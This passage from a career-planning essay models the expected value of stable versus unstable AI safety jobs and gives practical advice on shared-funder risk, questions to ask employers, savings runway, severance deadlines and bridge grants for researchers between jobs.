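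A person who takes the unstable job spends an expected 1.67 of the four years outside it. A 70% chance of a six-month gap takes away 0.35 years, leaving 1.32 years in the next job. At 0.7 a year, that time adds 0.92 and raises the total from 3.03 to 3.95. The calculation counts the full gap even when the job ends in the last six months, so it slightly understates both totals.

With these numbers, the unstable job is the better choice if the next job is worth more than about 0.34 a year. A person could learn more by asking what she would do if the job ended than by spending weeks estimating whether an employer's hazard rate is 0.25 or 0.35.

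The next job is completely secure in the model, which Jarosch's results give some reason to doubt. If the next job instead has a hazard rate of 0.3 and nothing follows it, the unstable job is still worth more, at 3.69 compared with 3.57, but its lead shrinks from 0.28 to about 0.12.

Not knowing the hazard rate makes the unstable job slightly better than the average rate implies. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The expected time in the role is then 2.51 years, compared with 2.33 years at a constant rate of 0.3, because the job lasts a long time if the lower rate is correct. The longer the job lasts, the more reason the person has to think the rate is the lower one.

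The model also assumes that each month of work is worth something on its own, which is reasonable for an evaluator who finishes a report every few weeks but not for a four-year project that is useless until the end. The chance of finishing such a project is 67% in the stable job and 30% in the unstable one. If success is worth four years of work at each job's usual rate, the project's expected value is 2.68 in the stable job and 1.57 in the unstable one.

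### When the purpose changes but the pay continues

A job can lose most of its value without ending. Suppose the stable employer also has a hazard rate of 0.2 for changing the job's purpose. After such a change, the salary stays the same but the work is worth only 0.2 a year.

The two rates add up to 0.3, so the employee can expect 2.33 years of the work she wanted and 0.97 years of the changed job. If she stays until the job ends and then finds work worth 0.7 after six months, the four years are worth 2.90. If she notices the change in purpose and resigns immediately, then finds the same kind of work after the same gap, they are worth 3.25. Even then, the job that looked stable is worth much less than the unstable one, which is worth 3.95 if it keeps its purpose.

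A job can change before it begins. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that suggested other roles to people who had applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risks. A candidate who accepts one of these roles may join the company she wanted but do none of the risk-reduction work she applied for.

### When one failure closes the fallback jobs too

The unstable job has the higher value in the model because the worker can take another job if it ends. That advantage disappears if the event that ends the job also eliminates the alternatives, as FTX's collapse did for people whose other possible employers also relied on its money.

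Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit has a second nonprofit in mind as a fallback, and it can hire her in nine years out of ten. Both organizations depend on the same donor, and the year the second one can't hire her is the year that donor stops giving, which is when she would need the job. She therefore needs to know how likely the fallback is to be open if her own job has just ended, not how often it is open overall.

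Suppose that, in the model, the end of the unstable job sometimes leaves the person with no fallback for the rest of the four years, while the person in the stable job has separate fallbacks. The unstable job then has the higher total only if this happens in fewer than about 30% of its endings. If it happens in half of them, the unstable job's total falls to 3.49, below the stable job's 3.67.

Athey and colleagues cite research showing that when many people lose their jobs at once and compete for a few suitable openings, their losses depend on the size of the local market. In a field of about 1,100 people, if one medium-sized organization closed, a dozen specialists could end up competing for the same two vacancies.

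A wider downturn can also make it harder to find a good job elsewhere. Acabbi and colleagues found that people who changed jobs in recessions joined less productive firms on average, and that openings shrank most at the better firms. A slump in AI investment could lead companies to cut safety teams while also reducing the wealth of donors who hold AI shares. Someone who planned to move from a lab to a nonprofit would then find that the same slump threatened both jobs.

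Separate sources of money seem to help. Tham and colleagues found no effect of late funding on the jobs or pay of staff in laboratories with more than one of the main federal grants. The grants all came from one agency, though, so they would have helped less if it had stopped paying altogether. An adviser at 80,000 Hours similarly recommends applying for backup roles and not concentrating on a small number of organizations.

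### Caution about income and caution about impact

In the model's second case, the unstable job has the higher average but also a 70% chance of six months without work. Someone with a child and no savings could sensibly turn it down. Money matters more to people when they have little of it, so losing $30,000 usually hurts more than gaining $30,000 helps.

The usual argument for taking more risk with impact is that benefits to other people don't have diminishing returns. *Be more ambitious*, an article from 80,000 Hours, points out that helping two people is twice as good as helping one. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives saves 20 on average, while a 90% chance of saving 10 saves 9. The article therefore advises people to make sure they could cope with failing, and then to maximize their impact while settling for "good enough" in their personal lives.

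80,000 Hours has long argued that people who want to do good can gain more from risky careers than others can. Its *Salary or startup?* makes this argument while discussing a Google engineer who is tempted to spend his savings on starting a company. The advisers quoted in its *Anonymous answers* disagree about how much risk to take. One says talented young people are probably too cautious from an altruistic point of view, while others recommend building up savings or tell academics to limit their risks.

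Taking a risk has no value in itself. *Does it make sense for EAs to be more risk seeking*, a discussion among people in the effective altruism movement, includes one contributor's comparison of two ways to earn money to give away. The risky career leaves a person $45,000 to live on with 80% probability, $50,000 with 10% and $275,000 with 10%, and provides $31,500 for charity on average. A safe job paying $100,000 lets the same person give away $32,000 and live on $68,000 for certain.

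The average amount left to live on is almost the same in both cases, at $68,500 and $68,000. But the safe job provides more for the charity, and the risky one would probably leave the donor with $45,000 to live on. A risky career has to offer a higher average to be worth the risk, as the unstable job in the model does when a decent job follows it.

The case for risking impact also assumes that people's gambles are independent. *Be more ambitious* imagines thousands of readers each pursuing a project with a 10% chance of success, so that hundreds succeed. If 100 people take the unstable job at separate organizations, their total impact will probably be close to the expected total. But if they all work for groups with the same donor, that donor's failure can stop all 100 at once, and there may be nobody left to continue the work. A cautious person might reasonably worry about that even if she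 cares only about impact.

That article, written before FTX collapsed, used Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of someone who had succeeded by aiming high. Its advice to aim high excluded paths that might do serious harm, and FTX turned out to be one of them. When a failure hurts customers and other people's projects, the damage is far greater than the time lost by the person who took the risk.

A risky career path can be good for a field and still be bad advice for one person. *The career and the community* (2019) gives the example of senior executives at the World Bank. Effective altruists would benefit greatly from having some of their own in that role, but it is hard to tell any particular student to stake a career on getting there. The post suggests that after a couple of years on that path, the student would have a much clearer idea of their prospects and could then switch. People can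 approach an unstable safety job the same way if the skills are useful elsewhere.

People may also value job security more than is good for society. In the model in Jarosch's 2014 draft, workers without public support overvalue security relative to productivity, and unemployment benefits can leave people better off. If this applies to AI safety, a grant that covers a few months between jobs might let people choose more useful work even if they are no more willing to take risks.

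### If the next few years matter most

Some people expect AI to transform society within a few years. In an interview recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, cited an Anthropic co-founder's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. On that view, work done now may be much more valuable than work done in the 2030s, and a job that lasts only two years might cover most of the period that matters.

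Changing which years count in the model can show the effect. The table uses the same two jobs, with the assumption that nothing follows either.

| Years that count | Stable job | Unstable job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two | 1.81 | 1.96 |
| First three | 2.59 | 2.57 |
| All four | 3.30 | 3.03 |
| Last two | 1.48 | 1.07 |

When only the first two years count, the unstable job is worth more, even without a fallback. When the first three years count, the two jobs are worth almost the same. But even with short timelines, the stable job is worth more if the important moment comes at the end of the period and the person needs to be in the role then.

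That second possibility is realistic. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign important treaties, and advises people to get into the best position to help before then. An evaluator who loses her job a month before such a launch would miss the most important work. But if she could move to another job worth 0.7 after six months, the last row would be nearly a tie, at 1.79 for the stable job and 1.80 for the unstable one.

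The effect of instability also depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours notes that people who spread ideas or build movements get compounding returns, because the people they persuade then persuade others. They have more reason to start early, even in an insecure job. For alignment research, the total amount done before AI reaches human level matters most, so a month of good work in the second year may be worth as much as one in the first.

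80,000 Hours has given more weight to AI timelines in its recent advice. In February 2024, it wrote in *Our new series on building skills* that timelines made little difference to whether someone should do a PhD in machine learning. In its later career guide, it says that someone who expects everything to change within five years should be much less willing to delay useful work. Todd described three scenarios in his interview, from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone should plan for the shortest. A senior official can use her influence immediately, but a new graduate has little yet and may do more good by preparing for later.

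According to the guide, a year of training is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon if it makes someone 30% more productive for the next four years. The person gives up one year of ordinary work and gains the equivalent of 1.2 years. But that assumes they can use the skill for all four years. If the skill is useful only in the current job, such as knowing one company's internal software, the expected gain is 0.99 years at a hazard rate of 0.1 and 0.70 at a rate of 0.3, both less than the year given up.

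## What a person can do about the risk

A researcher can find out how exposed a job is before she takes it and arrange to lose less if it ends, though she can't stop a donor from going bankrupt or a minister from closing an institute. Most of these precautions are easy, except saving money, which is hardest for junior staff and people with dependants.

### Questions to ask before accepting

A candidate has the most bargaining power between getting an offer and signing it. She can spend an hour asking questions then with little downside beyond some awkwardness.

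| Employer | Questions | A worrying answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | How many months could you pay everyone from money in hand? What share of your income comes from the largest funder, and when does it next decide on renewal? | The funder decides a month before the money runs out |
| University | When does my contract end, and what money would pay for a renewal? Who approves hires, and when did they last refuse one? | The group has donors but hasn't been able to hire all year |
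| Government unit | Is the post permanent, fixed-term or a secondment? When does probation end? Does a law establish the unit? | One official created the unit, and most of its staff are on probation |
| Company | Who leads the team, and to whom does that person report? What happened to earlier safety teams and their members? | Nobody can say where the last team's members went |

A person can judge the risk at a nonprofit better by comparing the date its money runs out with the date its main funder decides on further funding. If a group has nine months of money and the funder decides in month eight, staff would hear about a refusal one month before their pay stops. A decision in month three would leave them six months to look for work. The Center for AI Policy had only 30 days left when Green-Lowe publicly appealed for money.

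The largest funder will often be Coefficient Giving, which *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates donated about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. A candidate can't easily avoid depending on Coefficient, so knowing when the grant is up for renewal may help her more than knowing who funds it. She can check some of the answers herself, since large funders list many of their grants online and US nonprofits' tax returns are public, though the returns are often more than a year old.

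Candidates for a job at a university institute are most likely to forget to ask whether the university has refused to let the institute hire. Anyone who had asked this at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2021 would have learned about the hiring freeze that eventually emptied it. Someone joining a government unit on loan can protect her income, even if the unit closes, by getting her right to return to her old post in writing.

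Large companies often keep paying people whose team they dissolve, so the questions to ask a company are mostly about the risk of losing the role, the team or the purpose of the work. It also helps to ask who decides how much computing power the team gets, and to ask a former employee the same questions.

There doesn't seem to be any study of whether candidates who ask such questions keep their jobs longer. The answers also don't bind the employer, and a manager who describes the team honestly can still lose it a month later. A candidate can therefore ask the employer to put the most important points in the offer letter, such as a notice period, severance pay or the right to publish. A small nonprofit that can't afford severance might still promise to tell staff when its runway falls below six months.

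A bad answer isn't always a reason to refuse. Rejecting every unstable employer could cost a researcher her most useful years of work.

### Ten months of savings

Savings protect mainly against a gap in pay. 80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*, which dates from 2015, calls the number of months a person could easily live without working her personal runway. It recommends at least six to 12 months for most of its readers, and up to 24 for those who want more flexibility. For someone with $30,000 saved and costs of $3,000 a month:

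$$\frac{\$30{,}000}{\$3{,}000 \text{ per month}} = 10 \text{ months}$$

Whether ten months is enough depends on how long it takes to find another job. Four people have described long searches in AI safety.

*From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* is by a 57-year-old urban planning consultant who made 51 applications in 2024 and early 2025. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes how its author, a former software developer in Canada, took a master's degree in international affairs and then applied for AI policy jobs. *Stop applying and get to work* is by someone who started looking for a way into AI safety in March 2025. Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*.

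| Searcher | Time spent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urban planning consultant | About 18 months | Operations director at MATS |
| Former software developer | Up to a year | Gave up without getting an interview |
| Author of *Stop applying* | 7 months | Advised others to start useful work without waiting for a job |
| Web designer | About 6 months | Promising leads, but no paid contract yet |

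Ten months would not have paid for the one search known to have ended in a job. But all four job seekers were trying to enter the field, and someone who has just lost a safety job already has relevant experience and contacts. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* calls the prospects of former frontier lab staff generally strong, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. People who find a job in a month are also less likely to write about it. Ten months is probably plenty for an experienced alignment researcher but may be too little for an administrator in her first safety job.

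The figure also depends on her expenses. A US employee who loses her employer's health insurance and pays $600 a month for her own has 8.3 months, not ten. If she can cut her total costs to $2,400 a month, she has 12.5 months. She may also be unable to start looking right away. A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* wrote that layoffs often come with burnout, which can take a while to recover from. Two months of rest would leave eight of the original ten months for the search.

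Savings can also help a person find a better next job. Suppose the unstable job from the earlier model, worth 1.3 a year, ends with two of the four years left. If her savings let her search for six months and she then finds work worth 0.7 a year, she gets 1.05 from the remaining time. If she has to take the first job she finds, and it is worth 0.3 a year, she gets 0.6.

High pay does little to protect an employee if her spending rises with it. An engineer who takes home $15,000 a month and spends $6,000 saves enough each month to cover another month and a half of expenses. If her spending rises to $13,000, each month's savings cover less than five days. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests that lab employees should live well below their salary so that they don't feel pressure to stay just to keep up their standard of living. Equity that an employee can't sell won't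 cover her expenses, and waiting for it to vest can keep her in a job she would otherwise leave.

80,000 Hours also considers whether people could pool their savings. Four people who each have a one-in-four chance of losing their job, and would each need $20,000 if they did, could put in $5,000 each, which would cover the one job loss expected on average. But even if their risks were independent, there would be a 26% chance that two or more lost their jobs and the pool ran short. A pool would work better if its members had different kinds of employer, because four friends who all depended on FTX would have needed the money in the same week.

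### Work and references that outlast the team

Portable work, such as published papers, public code, and skills that other employers use, makes it easier to resume a role elsewhere after a team ends. A researcher who publishes anyway gives up almost nothing to produce it, but an evaluator whose reports are secret has to persuade her managers to release something, such as a description of her methods without the dangerous details.

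People trying to enter AI safety often hear that they should write in public. Marais doubted that this was a good use of most people's time, and Ben West, who was hiring generalists, agreed with her in the comments. He thought people should be advised to show clear success in the kind of work they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. A theorist has little to show except her writing, but an operations manager might do better to document how she made her organization's hiring faster.

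A person with a good manager may feel she has enough references and neglect to find more. If the manager leaves in the same dispute that ends the team, other employers might regard her best reference as a troublemaker. The planning consultant gave MATS only one reference from his old career and three from contract work and a training program he had done during his search. He had met those three partly through unpaid work, including six months as a part-time volunteer for a small research group. Someone already employed in the field can get outside references more easily, by writing a paper with people elsewhere or helping to supervise a student.

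OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 show that outside contacts can also put a job at risk. A safety researcher should get written permission for outside collaborations and keep them on channels the employer has approved. This slows the collaboration, but she will have proof of approval if a new manager objects.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

An employee can write a list of conditions for leaving in an afternoon. The list is meant to help her notice mission drift, which savings and references don't do. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests setting yellow lines, at which she would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which she has committed to leave.

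The list works only if she can tell when a line has been crossed. "If the company becomes reckless" is a useless line, because she will judge recklessness by her colleagues' standards. A yellow line could be her team getting a new model less than a week before launch twice in a row, and a red line could be managers telling her to remove a serious finding from a report. She can use the four questions for recognizing drift to find such events.

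lovkush, in *When would you leave Anthropic*, goes further, arguing that frontier lab employees who worry about catastrophic risks are obliged to state their red lines publicly and regularly. A public promise is harder to abandon quietly, and it tells outsiders what to watch for. It could also mark the employee as someone who is planning to leave, and she may be unable to explain the reasons for a line without revealing confidential plans. Giving the list to a friend who doesn't work at the company keeps much of the benefit at less risk.

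There is little evidence that writing a list of red lines for resigning works. No one has compared employees who wrote one with employees who didn't, and an employee whose line is crossed can always decide that she drew it badly. Sometimes she will be right, since a team might get a model late because of an ordinary technical delay. This is a reason to also have yellow lines, which lead to a conversation with a manager before anyone resigns. Acting on a red line also takes savings, and an employee with only two weeks' worth may be unable to resign.

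### The first weeks after a job ends

Employers often give a dismissed employee a severance agreement while she is still in shock, but she rarely has to sign it that day. California's government code gives her at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. US federal law gives anyone aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, and seven days after signing to change their mind. In Britain, a settlement agreement that gives up the right to claim unfair dismissal is normally valid only if the employee has taken independent advice on it.

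A lawyer can weigh the company's severance offer against the value of the claims the employee would give up and any limits on what she could say afterwards. An hour or two of a lawyer's time might cost several hundred dollars. Three months' severance at $12,000 a month is $36,000, so even a small improvement in the terms can cover the fee.

Other deadlines keep running while she thinks:

- A retaliation complaint to California's Labor Commissioner is normally due within a year.
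- Federal employees who have a right of appeal usually have 30 days to use it.
- Britain long allowed three months less a day to start an unfair dismissal claim. A 2025 act extends this to six months, so anyone dismissed around the changeover needs to check which limit applies.
- In the US, someone leaving an employer's health plan usually has at least 60 days to choose to continue the coverage at her own expense.

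A departing employee can also negotiate for a later end date. This can be worth more to a foreign employee than the same amount in cash, because the most common kind of US work visa allows at most 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, however much she has saved. Any departing employee could also ask for permission to finish and publish a paper, or for an agreed reference.

An employee should leave confidential files where they are, even if they seem to prove that the company treated her badly. Copying them could give the company a legitimate complaint against her, and a lawyer can tell her how to preserve evidence lawfully. It is safer to agree with the company in writing on a description of her work that she can use in interviews. An agreed description matters most to people whose main projects never became public.

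### Bridge grants and fellowships in 2026

In 2026, several funders offered money that could support people between jobs. A bridge grant covers lost pay and sometimes lets a person continue the same research.

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay people to spend a set period moving into work on AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot, a training organization, also makes smaller awards, listed in *Grants*. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for independent study, graduate degrees and career breaks. The Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons, both new this year, consider funding individuals, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* and *Closing the LTFF*.

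| Source | Amount | Time to a decision | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Average award so far is about $3,200 |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | Full-time only, and a grantee who finds a job returns what is left |
| Coefficient Giving | Depends on the plan | About 6 weeks | Other income can reduce the grant |
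| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | Slow in its first months | Started with about $1 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies | About 2 months in the first round | One round roughly every three months |

An average Rapid Grant would cover about one month of the $3,000 monthly budget. An $18,000 grant would make ten months of savings last 16. BlueDot had awarded 84 of its larger grants by November, averaging about $63,000 each. It can't send money to some countries, including India and China.

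These programs mainly help people enter the field, and a researcher who has just lost a safety job may not look like someone in transition. Coefficient is the clearest exception, because it accepts people who already work on catastrophic risks. One of its examples is a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to explore a move into risk reduction. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* also invited proposals for sabbaticals and transition stipends, but only for work on that subject.

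The five sources are less independent than they look. Coefficient funds BlueDot, and in May 2026 it said that for several weeks the two would jointly evaluate applications to its career program. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, also contributed to the first Lightcone Commons round.

Funders can close too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, many of them small grants to individuals, announced in August that it was closing. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Anyone relying on a bridge grant should check each year that the funder still exists.

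University staff who lose federal money can look to science philanthropies, which have started programs to retain early-career researchers. Harvey Fineberg, a retired foundation president, says in Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) that these can only "fill gaps, not gulfs".

Sometimes the employer can get bridge funding instead of an individual. Manifund, an online platform for public grants, lists two grants in April 2026 totaling $150,000 in bridge funding for the nonprofit Lyptus Research. Staff can't arrange this alone, but they can ask whether their director has tried.

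Fellowships pay too, but they run on fixed dates. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals, and said about 75% of fellows continued into a funded extension of six to 12 months. The summer round of the *Pivotal Research Fellowship*, a nine-week program in London, began on 29 June but closed to applications on 3 May, so anyone who lost a job after that would have had to wait for another round.

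Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on the MATS application alone and not getting in. SPAR, another research program, accepted around 18% of applicants to yeedrag's cohort. It first rejected yeedrag too, but two mentors were surprised, and yeedrag got a place after talking to the organizers. An applicant can politely ask about a surprising rejection with little effort.

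### When hedging costs too much

Preparing for the end of a job takes time and attention away from the job. In the two-job model, an employee in the unstable job who spends a tenth of her working time on applications, networking and side projects gives up about 0.30 of the job's total value of 3.03. If she would find a decent next job anyway, avoiding the six-month gap between jobs would gain her only about 0.25, so that much preparation isn't worth it.

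The answer changes if she might never find another suitable job. The next job adds 0.92 to her total, so spending a tenth of her time is worthwhile if it raises her chance of getting one by more than about 33 percentage points. For most people with a good record, an hour or two a week is probably closer to the right amount. Saving money has the advantage of taking no working time.

Hedging can also change which work a person chooses. A researcher who always wants something publishable within six months may avoid the three-year project she was hired for. If everyone on a team starts interviewing as soon as its leader looks unhappy, the team may collapse even though the company had no plan to close it. On the other hand, someone who can afford to leave can more easily disagree with her manager, which is part of doing safety research well.

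Much of this advice assumes spare money. Someone who saves $500 a month needs five years to save $30,000, which covers ten months of expenses at $3,000 a month. A parent who spends $5,000 a month would need $50,000 to cover the same ten months, and saving that at the same rate would take more than eight years. The planning consultant said family support and financial flexibility had let him search without a deadline, and *Stop applying and get to work* limits its advice to readers with a sufficient financial safety net.

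Karen Maria Alston, who was making a similar move, asked in a comment on Marais's post whether the field was selecting people who can withstand long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income. Marais wondered whether some such selection was appropriate in a field that depends on a small pool of donors. That may be realistic, but family wealth doesn't indicate whether a person will do good safety research.

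People without savings can get some of the same protection from the terms of a job. A two-year contract with the salary already funded, or a secondment with a guaranteed post to return to, gives a junior researcher time she couldn't afford on her own. She may have to turn down a more exciting open-ended job to get it, but that is sensible if she has a child to support and only one month's rent in her account. If the contract lets her save, she can take the riskier job later.
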